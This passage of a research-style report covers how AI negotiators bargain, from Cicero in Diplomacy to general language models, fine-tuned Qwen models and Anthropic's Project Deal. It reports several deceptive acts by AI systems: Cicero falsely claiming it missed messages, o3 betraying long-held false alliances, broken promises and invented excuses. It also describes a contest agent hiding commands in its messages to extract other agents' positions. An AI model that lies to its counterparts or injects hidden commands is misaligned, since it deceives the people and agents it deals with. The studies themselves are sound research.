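Here π*ᵢ* is the player's policy, meaning the probability of each set of orders the player might give, and π₋*ᵢ* is the other players' policies. The player's expected value is u*ᵢ*. The human-like policy learned by imitation is τ*ᵢ*, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's policy departs from it. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing.

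If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best choice is to give each order a probability proportional to τ*ᵢ* × exp(expected value ÷ λ). Suppose that in a certain position people hold their ground 80% of the time and join an ally's attack 20% of the time, even though attacking is worth 0.30 on average and holding only 0.20. The formula then gives:

| λ | Probability of joining the attack |
|---|---|
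| 1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 97% |

### What the penalty does to human habits

The penalty applies equally to departures from a useful convention and departures from a harmful mistake. A human habit therefore persists unless it lowers the player's expected score by a lot relative to λ. The formula also rules out any order to which the imitation model assigns zero probability, however good that order would be. If people's fixed-pie beliefs made them turn down helpful alliances, a system with a large λ would turn them down too.

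Cicero avoided much of this by using a larger λ to predict other players' moves than to choose its own. With the λ of 0.003 it used for its own moves, Cicero would join the attack in the example above if joining were worth only about 0.004 more than holding, and the actual difference is 0.10. So Cicero expected other players to follow human habits but mostly did not follow them itself. It could predict that a suspicious neighbour would refuse an alliance without being suspicious in the same way.

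Cicero also had little opportunity to project its own priorities onto other players. Its planner estimated the value of a position separately for each player, and the rules of Diplomacy give every player the goal of gaining supply centres. Its assumptions about what other players valued therefore came from its design, regardless of what its language model had learned from human messages.

In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes how both systems departed from human habits. Experienced players usually defend their home centres, but Diplodocus, playing England, once abandoned its entire homeland to push into territory it could defend better, and ended the game in an extremely strong position. In another game it invaded Zijlstra's Austria, then won back his trust by repeatedly supporting his units when they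 didn't need it. It attacked once he had left himself a little exposed. The signal worked only because Diplodocus had learned how people interpret such support.

### Cicero against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was an AI. It averaged a score of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. An equal share would be 14.3%, and because the scores add up to 100%, Cicero's opponents had to average less than 14.3% if Cicero averaged more. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

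Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues give an example of Cicero seeking joint gains. Cicero, playing France, was fighting England, and both would have done better to stop. It offered to let England focus on Russia while France turned to Italy. The developers then tested different replies from England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England's fleet would withdraw, and began to move its own armies away from the coast. When England's reply was hostile, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and left its armies where they were.

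In a test game, Cicero and one of its developers, who was playing Turkey, were competing for Tunis. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called those targets impossible, Cicero spelled out the moves that would capture Rome, and Turkey gave way. The exchange resembles logrolling, but Cicero showed Turkey a better option without giving up any of its own goals.

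A negotiator with the fixed-pie bias would probably not have made either proposal. But both came from the planner, which calculated the value of the moves for each side, so they are weak evidence of what a language model trained on human conversations would have proposed without it. The developers also note that Cicero considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves. It could not deliberately ask a question to learn what an ally wanted, which is how human negotiators often discover that their interests differ.

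### Tactics or talk

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero needed its messages. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the messages were ordinary English, only statements about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of real message added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a margin of error that easily included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

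However, copies of the same planner may have little to tell each other, so this does not show that Cicero could have stayed silent when playing with people. The researchers' second experiment had 24 games with two to four people in each, and Cicero filled the other seats. The people knew that they would face an AI. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. It averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

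Before each round of talks, the human players entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers took Cicero's plans from its records. A program then extracted proposed moves from the messages. Persuasion counted as successful if a player ordered a move that someone had suggested and that the player had not originally planned. A commitment counted as broken if a player agreed to a move but did not order it.

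| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages the receiver marked as a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% | 7.1% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% | – |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% | – |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Some of that gap may exist because players resisted an opponent they knew was a machine, since by the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents were Cicero. The figures for broken commitments are rougher, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real.

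People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another, although it seems to have broken its word less. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of all the messages people sent were deliberate lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people. People sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other, but they also lied to it at a higher rate. About 5.3% of their messages to Cicero were lies, compared with about 2.0% of their messages to each other.

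Counting lies also misses how Cicero misled people. According to Zijlstra, it often stopped writing to a player once it planned to attack them, because its filters rejected every honest message as too damaging to its plans. If cooperating with a player it had just annoyed was still useful, it often opened the next round by apologising and claiming that it hadn't seen their message in time. Players often accepted this. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero picked up the excuse from its training data, where people use it after a silence. The excuse is a small but clear example of a human bargaining habit that a system probably learned by imitation, and it doesn't involve a false belief about the other side.

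### General-purpose models at the board

In June 2025 the newsletter and software company Every had ordinary language models play the full game against one another. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, which played seven at a time and could each send up to five messages a turn. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) reports that the models behaved very differently from one another. OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners. In one game it organised a coalition against Gemini 2.5 Pro while secretly protecting Gemini from elimination, then won. Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat, and DeepSeek-R1 opened one game with a threat to burn a rival's fleet.

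These are highlights from dozens of games, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, measured some of this behaviour under controlled conditions. The model under test always played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Across 20 games each, o3 and Kimi-K2 scored highest on a measure that combined survival, centres and early wins, but their lead over the next few models was within the margin of error.

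GPT-4o identified the promises that four models made in eight games and checked them against each model's next orders. The table shows how often each model broke each kind of promise.

| Model | Staying out of the way | Not attacking | Attacking together | Supporting a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
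| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little of them and break those that limit their freedom. Incompetence could also explain the pattern. A model can keep a promise to stay out of the way by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires an order that exactly matches the ally's move. The researchers found that untrained models seldom gave support orders and often got them wrong. A broken promise of support may therefore be a mistake, so the figures for promises not to attack, where Kimi-K2 stands out, are better evidence of betrayal.

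The models also rated every other power on a scale from enemy (−2) to ally (+2). As they gained centres, all the models except Claude Opus 4 sharply lowered their ratings of the other powers. That exception fits Every's description of the Claude models as peaceful. A peaceful model can still play well; Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025) calls Claude Sonnet 4 a strong player even without special prompts.

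Other powers stayed on unusually good terms with o3, even when it had a large army. To test whether these friendships held it back, Duffy and colleagues ran the games again without messages. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was 0.65 points with messages and 3.1 without, but the first figure was too uncertain to establish that the lead really grew. If this explanation is right, o3 was reluctant to take centres from its allies, which is close to the opposite of treating them as rivals for a fixed pie.

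Prompts strongly affected how the models played. With a basic prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. Three increasingly aggressive prompts brought this down to 24.1%. With the last of these, which told the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three. That prompt also contained more examples of support orders, which may explain some of the improvement. Every reports that aggressive prompts also turned GPT-5 from a weak player into a serious contender. These results cover only moves and wins, so they don't show whether an aggressive prompt makes a model break more promises.

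In a separate test, Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all run by Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to fairness, empathy or reason. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that human players who apologised in their messages tended to gain more centres that year (a correlation of 0.18), as did those who discussed specific moves (0.24) or built rapport (0.20). These correlations may arise simply because players who are doing well have more allies to write to. The researchers also trained three small models on messages from people who were gaining ground. The models' mix of tactics became more human, but they did not play any games, so it is unknown whether they also bargained more like people.

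Newer models now play Diplomacy too. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a variant set in China's Warring States period, in which a player needs 14 of the 27 centres to win. Each copy has a persona drawn from historical and philosophical texts. Because every player is the same model, any difference in how they treat their allies must come from the persona, the position on the map or the course of the game. The design is therefore useful for studying prompts, but a model's behaviour while playing a ruthless ruler is little evidence of its own habits.

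### What players believe about their allies

The falling ratings in Duffy and colleagues' games come closest to measuring fixed-pie thinking in Diplomacy. A model that gains ground and then sees every other player as an enemy may have come to believe that nobody else can benefit from working with it. It may also be right about their hostility, since the other players have good reason to unite against a leader. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could ask the model before each turn which neighbours will attack it, then compare its answers with the neighbours' orders. A biased model would expect attacks from neighbours who keep cooperating. Cicero's planner already makes such predictions as probabilities.

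Even that would test only part of the bias. In Diplomacy everyone wants centres, so a model that projects its own aims onto the others will usually be right. The powers differ in which centres they want and how soon, and none of these studies asked the models about that. A model could have the habit Li, Chen and colleagues found in *Mind or Message?*, filling gaps in its knowledge with its own priorities, for years of game time without anyone noticing.

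There is even less evidence on self-serving bias, although Diplomacy would suit a test of it. An experimenter could pause a game and ask all seven players what share of the final score they expect. Accurate forecasts would add up to 100% on average, so a total of 150% would reveal the same overconfidence as in the debates. Asking one model about the same board as France, as Germany and as an outsider would show whether playing a side caused the error. The same procedure could test judgments of fairness by asking who deserves a disputed centre such as Tunis.

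## How fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompts change the bargaining

Any stage of a language model's training could make it bargain too softly or too stubbornly. In a 2026 experiment, two small models roughly doubled their share of the surplus after learning to copy a larger model's negotiations, then lost the gain when further training rewarded good outcomes. Prompts also change how agents bargain, but in two marketplaces run by Anthropic, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. These experiments recorded deals and prices rather than beliefs about the other side, so they are better evidence about soft bargaining than about the fixed-pie bias.

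### Where a habit could come from

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Instruction tuning then trains it to answer requests, and preference tuning steers it towards answers that people like. Some models are also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with a measurable result, which could include bargaining. Finally, whoever deploys the model writes a prompt that specifies what to bargain for and how.

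| Stage | What it could teach a negotiator | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | How people usually haggle, including their mistakes | Copies of one model trained on text with different bargaining in it |
| Instruction and preference tuning | To be helpful, polite and easy to agree with | One model before and after each kind of tuning |
| Reinforcement learning on deals | Whatever earns the most reward against its practice partner | One model before and after, with different rewards and partners |
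| Prompt | Goals, tactics and tone | One model with randomly assigned prompts |

The best test of whether a model inherited a bias from human text would be to compare it before and after preference tuning. But a model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably follow instructions, so given the prompt for the job offer, it might generate more instructions or write both sides' lines. An experimenter could instead give both versions the start of a written negotiation, ending where the recruiter offers to meet in the middle, and measure the probability each version gives to accepting and to making a counter-offer.

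The same method can test beliefs by having both versions complete a half-finished copy of the recruiter's points table. If the version without preference tuning already fills it in by reversing the candidate's own table, the fixed-pie assumption probably came from the training text.

Comparing finished models can't replace this test. GPT-5 found more joint surplus than Claude Opus 4.5 in PieArena, but the two differ in size, training text and every later stage of training, and any of these could explain the gap.

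### Talking like people

Some habits of model negotiators clearly come from human text. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold employees' real belongings. One agent asked for about $75 for an old folding bike. The buyer's agent, told to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, suggested meeting in the middle at $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted at once.

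In another conversation, about borrowing a colleague's dog for a day, an agent said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a human interacting online. The excuse resembles Cicero's claim that it hadn't seen a message in time.

The source of the decision to concede is harder to identify. An agent may split the difference because people in its training text do so, or because preference tuning taught it to be accommodating and "split the difference" is the usual way to express that.

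The early systems are a partial test of the first stage, because researchers knew exactly which negotiations they had learned from. But the model trained to imitate the human negotiators in Deal or No Deal conceded more readily than they did, partly because it favoured likely wordings. Many agents still run on settings that favour likely wordings.

### Learning from chosen examples

Developers can also change a negotiator's habits by choosing better examples to train it on. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt, AgreeMate (2024), in which researchers had a model write haggling dialogues with step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuned Llama-based models on them. Fairness and the rate of agreement both improved.

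In 2023, Fu and colleagues had models haggle in self-play while another model acted as a critic, then put the strongest transcripts into the prompt as examples. The models got better prices without further training. This suggests that they could already bargain harder than they did by default, and that a poor result without examples doesn't show the limit of a model's ability.

### Two small models learn to haggle

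Bergemann and colleagues followed two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B (8 and 14 billion parameters), through two stages of training. Their experiment is therefore much more informative about causes than a comparison of finished models. Each negotiation concerned one product from a Craigslist or Amazon listing. The seller named a price first, and both sides then exchanged messages and formal offers for up to ten rounds. Each side had a private reservation value and could look up the product's past prices. In some negotiations the buyer's reservation value was below the seller's, so the right result was no deal.

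The training had two steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, negotiated with copies of itself. The Qwen models learned to reproduce its turns, including the private thoughts before each action, from a filtered set of these negotiations.
2. The Qwen models then bargained against GPT-4.1, sometimes as the buyer and sometimes as the seller. They made eight attempts at each negotiation, and reinforcement learning made the behaviour in the better attempts more probable. A penalty kept them close to what they had learned in the first step, much as Cicero's training kept it close to human play.

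The second step used this reward for each attempt:

*R* = 0.5 × *format* + 0.5 × *execution* + 0.5 × *consistency* + *share*

Each of the four parts ranges from 0 to 1. *Format* is the fraction of messages containing a readable action, and *execution* is the fraction of those actions that ran without an error. *Consistency* falls if the agent accepts worse terms than it refused earlier, or proposes worse terms than the other side has already rejected. *Share* is the fraction of the surplus the agent gets, or zero if there is no deal. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points therefore have nothing to do with the price.

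The researchers tested each version in 800 negotiations for each combination of role and opponent. One opponent was GPT-4.1 and the other was OpenAI's o3-mini, which the Qwen models had not negotiated against in training. The first four rows cover negotiations where a good deal was possible, and the last two cover negotiations where it was not.

| Model and role | Opponent | Measure | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
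|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | Share of surplus | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | Share of surplus | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | Deals reached | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller | o3-mini | Deals reached | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | Sales at a loss | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | Sales at a loss | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

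Imitating DeepSeek-R1 raised the models' share by 15 to 40 percentage points in both roles, at both sizes and against both opponents, but it made most of them worse at closing deals. The exception was the 8B buyer, which had started as the weakest negotiator. Its rate of reaching a deal with GPT-4.1 rose from 53.5% to 69.8%. Imitation seems to have taught it to negotiate coherently as well as to hold out for a larger share.

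In the fifth of negotiations where the 8B buyer's own limit was lowest, its share of the surplus against o3-mini rose from 1.8% before training to 31.5% after imitation. Its share also varied much less between cheap and expensive items than before, which suggests that it had learned to scale its offers to the value of the product rather than just memorizing good prices.

Imitation does not necessarily make a negotiator soft. After training on dialogues to copy, the AgreeMate models agreed more often, but most of the Qwen models agreed less often. The effect depends on the examples, and DeepSeek-R1's came from an agent whose prompt advised ambitious openings and small concessions.

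### Why the reward undid the gains

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. Suppose the 14B seller makes eight attempts to sell the same camera and earns full marks for format, execution and consistency every time. In six attempts it closes a deal for 40% of the surplus, so each is worth 1.9. In the other two it holds out and gets no deal, so each is worth 1.5. Training then compares each attempt with the group:

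advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The average is 1.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the deals get an advantage of about +0.6 and the failures about −1.7. Training makes the messages that led to the failures less likely, including good offers that the other side happened to refuse.

The 14B seller gained more overall by conceding more. After imitation training, it closed 49.3% of its possible deals with GPT-4.1, and its average share of the surplus in those deals stayed below about 68% even at the price levels where sellers did best. Counting failed deals as zero, it captured at most 34% of the surplus. After reinforcement learning, it closed 99.0% of deals with an average share of 40.2%, so it captured about 40% of the surplus on the same measure.

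The 8B buyer doesn't fit this explanation. After imitation training, it closed 69.8% of the possible deals with GPT-4.1 and got 40.8% of the surplus in those deals, or about 28% overall. After reinforcement learning, its share per deal fell to 20.4%, even though this share was the only part of the reward that concerned the price. It would have earned less than before even if it had closed every possible deal.

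The length of the talks may have contributed. Each round added about 1,100 tokens (pieces of words) to a conversation, and ten rounds came close to the training limit of 16,000. A conversation that exceeded the limit scored zero, losing even the marks for format. Giving in early avoids that risk. Longer talks also give the model more chances to make an inconsistent offer. Bergemann and colleagues tested neither possibility, but rerunning the second step with a higher limit would test the effect of the limit.

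The reward also did not teach the models when to refuse a deal. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's limit, the right choice is to refuse, but refusing and selling at a loss both add zero to the reward. The smaller model began selling at a loss again after reinforcement learning, while the larger model did so in at most 0.25% of cases at every stage. Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty for these sales.

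These results reverse the pattern in Deal or No Deal, where imitation produced a soft negotiator and reward training produced a stubborn one. The choice of practice partner can explain much of the difference. The earlier system practised against the soft imitator, while the Qwen models practised against GPT-4.1, which had its own limit and instructions to bargain hard. Chawla and colleagues had found the same effect on a smaller scale, when a system given a stubborn partner learned to compromise.

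The experiment can't show whether either step creates or removes the fixed-pie bias, because the two sides bargained only over price. Agents could add a side offer, and their prompt encouraged bonuses and bundles, but the reward did not count these, just as the score for CraigslistBargain did not count delivery. Training on such a reward gives a model no incentive to offer free delivery, even when the buyer wants it very much.

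### One prompt, five bargainers

Before the training experiment, Bergemann and colleagues had five larger models bargain in the same setting. Each model played both roles against every model, including a copy of itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. This appears to be the analysis that Yale announced without naming the models. The table covers negotiations in which a good deal was possible. The deal rates for DeepSeek-V3 are calculated from the study's combined scores.

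| Model | Buyer's share | Buyer's deals | Seller's share | Seller's deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

All five models had the same prompt, which advised them to open ambitiously and concede slowly, but they applied it very differently. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller and closed nearly all its deals. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than the rest. So a detailed prompt does not remove the differences between these models, although the experiment can't show which stage of training produced them.

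Among the buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up the largest part of its remaining room to concede in each round and stopped soonest, after 5.7 rounds on average. Bergemann and colleagues take this as a warning against building agents that are "helpful and agreeable" by default. Impatience describes the behaviour better, since an impatient buyer may give ground quickly and also leave early. An agreeable buyer ought to close more deals than the others, but Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the fewest. It was also an ordinary seller.

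Some models also sold at a loss under pressure from a strong opponent. With o3 as the buyer and no good deal possible, GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, even though the prompt prohibited such deals and told the agents to check each offer against their limit before accepting. When o3 was also the seller, it never sold at a loss.

### Warm prompts and dominant prompts

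Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, collected a much wider range of prompts by running a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent and could practise on the sale of a lamp and a negotiation between a landlord and a tenant. In the final round, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, then took part in two negotiations over several issues, one between a landlord and a tenant and the other between a recruiter and a job candidate. Every agent negotiated with every other agent, producing about 120,000 negotiations.

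GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). One of the researchers checked a sample of these ratings.

Agents with warmer prompts reached significantly more deals in every kind of negotiation. When there were several issues, they also earned more points and created more value for both sides. But in the deals that closed, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and created no more joint value. Their advantage came from avoiding failed talks, and they were no better at finding trades. Dominant agents earned more in the deals that closed, but the two sides together earned less.

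A warm agent can score higher overall than a cold one while scoring lower per deal. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations for 50 points each, and a cold agent closes 70% for 55 points each. Across all negotiations, the warm agent averages 45 points and the cold agent 38.5. Part of the five-point gap per deal might come from selection rather than concessions. Cold agents may fail in the hardest negotiations, where there is little to win, so only their easier deals enter the average.

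Warm agents thanked the other side more often and used more positive language. Dominant agents hedged less and asked more direct questions. Their deals were worth less in total, even though asking questions could reveal each side's priorities and lead to better trades. They may have used the answers to judge how far they could push. The entry that claimed the most value did this in an extreme form. It hid commands in its messages to make other agents reveal their positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less. Those agents rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

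The overall winner's prompt instead made the agent prepare at length before the talks by working out its own goals, the value of each issue, its price limits, the other side's likely priorities and a choice of strategies. The agent reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and ranked in the top 1% for joint value and the top 7% for the value it gained for itself. This is consistent with the gains from PieArena's planning harness. But planning instructions don't always help, since Cosentino and colleagues' give-and-ask template led to more failed talks and no better deals. The winning prompt's results also don't show which of its parts mattered.

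All of these agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues chose it partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models in their trials. That was sensible for a contest between prompts, but the results probably exaggerate how much a prompt can change a typical negotiator. The entrants also wrote their own prompts, so the warm ones may have differed in other ways, such as how clearly they explained when to settle. A cleaner test would compare otherwise identical prompts with and without the same few warm sentences.

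### The model or the instructions

Project Deal gives a different impression of how much prompts matter. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then traded without further human involvement in four copies of the market. Everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the copies, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

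In the mixed markets, people whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. A broken bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller both times.

The people represented by Opus and Haiku hardly noticed a difference between them. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance.

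Some participants had asked for a friendly agent and others for one that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Buyers who wanted aggressive bargaining paid no less than other buyers.

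Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the one between instructions. The estimates for instructions are also imprecise. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid $0.56 more on average, with a margin of error of roughly $4 either way, so the true effect could be a saving as large as the one from having Opus. The market was also friendly, since participants were trading with colleagues and using $100 that the company had given them.

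In Project Swap, the book exchange that followed in 2026, Anthropic addressed part of this problem. It varied both the models and the instructions itself, and reran every trading floor dozens of times. The model again affected how well the agents negotiated more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the first experiment, although the result still depends on which models and instructions are compared. In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games, changing the prompt was enough to make a small model win regularly.

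Larger and smaller models from the same company differ in more than ability. They may have had different preference tuning or different training on long tasks. So Anthropic's results are good evidence that the model affects the bargaining, but weak evidence about which of its features are responsible.

### Why models bargain softly

Bergemann and colleagues attribute poor bargaining to pretraining objectives that "reward fluency and agreeableness". They do not test this claim, and they probably have the wrong stage of training. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether the text is a polite acceptance or an angry refusal. If training makes models agreeable, preference tuning is a much more likely cause.

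Comparisons with the study's "before" models can't separate the two stages either, because "base" here means before the researchers' own training. The 14B seller could already follow a long prompt and close 97% of its possible deals, which a model fresh from pretraining would be unlikely to do.

The best evidence for trained agreeableness comes from models that give something away for nothing. Cosentino and colleagues' sellers did so despite being prompted to demand something in return. Chen and colleagues' models yielded more readily to arguments addressed to them than they predicted the real author would. Weak planning doesn't explain the second result, since the models only had to judge one reply. But o3 was also trained to be a helpful assistant, and it opened at three times its cost. Agreeable adjectives in the prompt didn't significantly change how far Takenami and colleagues' buyers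 gave way to a high first offer. If agreeableness is the cause, the task or later training can override it.

Weak planning explains missed trades better. In PieArena, several models already seemed to have accurate estimates of the other side's preferences, but they improved only when a planner told them to act on those estimates. The competition's winning prompt made its agent prepare in a similar way. The two strongest bargainers in Bergemann and colleagues' study, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are both reasoning models, and the Qwen models improved by copying a third reasoning model. Reasoning alone is not enough, since Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason before it answers and was the weakest buyer.

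Imitation of human compromise is the most likely source of habits such as splitting the difference and opening at round numbers. It is a less convincing explanation for softness in general, because in Deal or No Deal, people bargained harder than the systems trained to imitate them, and human text contains plenty of stubborn negotiators. Pretraining probably teaches a model many ways to bargain, both soft and hard, and later training and the prompt affect which of them appear. That would explain how a filtered set of tough examples could change the Qwen models so much.

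These causes can also combine. A model that loses track of its plan may fall back on the most familiar compromise, and preference tuning may make the politest compromise the most familiar. Comparing the same model at every training stage, with and without a planner, could separate their effects.

### Rewarding only one's own score

Training an agent to maximise its own points may strengthen the fixed-pie bias, because the reward gives it no reason to care what the other side gets. Whether it does depends on when the other side refuses a deal.

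Suppose training rewards the candidate's agent in the job offer only for her own points, and the practice recruiter accepts anything. The best deal for her is then the top salary, her favourite start date and the shared office, which gives her 160 points and him 20. Her agent never needs to learn the recruiter's priorities. This is roughly what happened in Deal or No Deal.

Suppose the recruiter refuses anything below his walk-away value of 60. An agent with the fixed-pie bias believes there are only 160 points to divide, so it expects him to refuse any deal that gives the candidate more than 100. But if the candidate takes the top salary and the shared office and meets him halfway on the start date, she gets 100 + 20 + 20 = 140 points and he gets 0 + 50 + 20 = 70. An agent that finds this deal earns 40 points more than the biased agent thought possible. Selfish training against a realistic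 partner therefore rewards the agent for losing the bias.

A reward that counts only the agent's own gain does not encourage it to find the best deal for both sides. The selfish deal is worth 210 points in total, while the deal that gives each side 120 is worth 240. Erdogan and colleagues' models behaved similarly when they knew the other side's exact values, taking a larger share of a smaller total. A reward that also counted the other side's gain would remove the conflict, but few people would want an agent that values their opponent's money as highly as their own.

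The effect on self-serving bias is less clear. After imitation, the 14B seller failed to close more than half of the deals that would have suited both sides, much like a plaintiff who expects too much from a judge. Reinforcement learning on the seller's own score ended this failure. But a seller can refuse a fair price as a tactic without believing it is unfair, and Bergemann and colleagues did not ask their models what they believed. They also did not reward accurate forecasts. Rewarding persuasive messages could even make forecasts worse if a model relies on its own arguments to predict the result, as the overconfident debaters may have done.

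The researchers could use the price histories in this experiment to test for self-serving bias. They could show each version of Qwen the same listing and past prices, tell it that it is the buyer or the seller, and ask what a neutral appraiser would consider a fair price. If the seller's answer is higher than the buyer's, the role has biased the judgment. Repeating the question before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning would show which step widens the gap.
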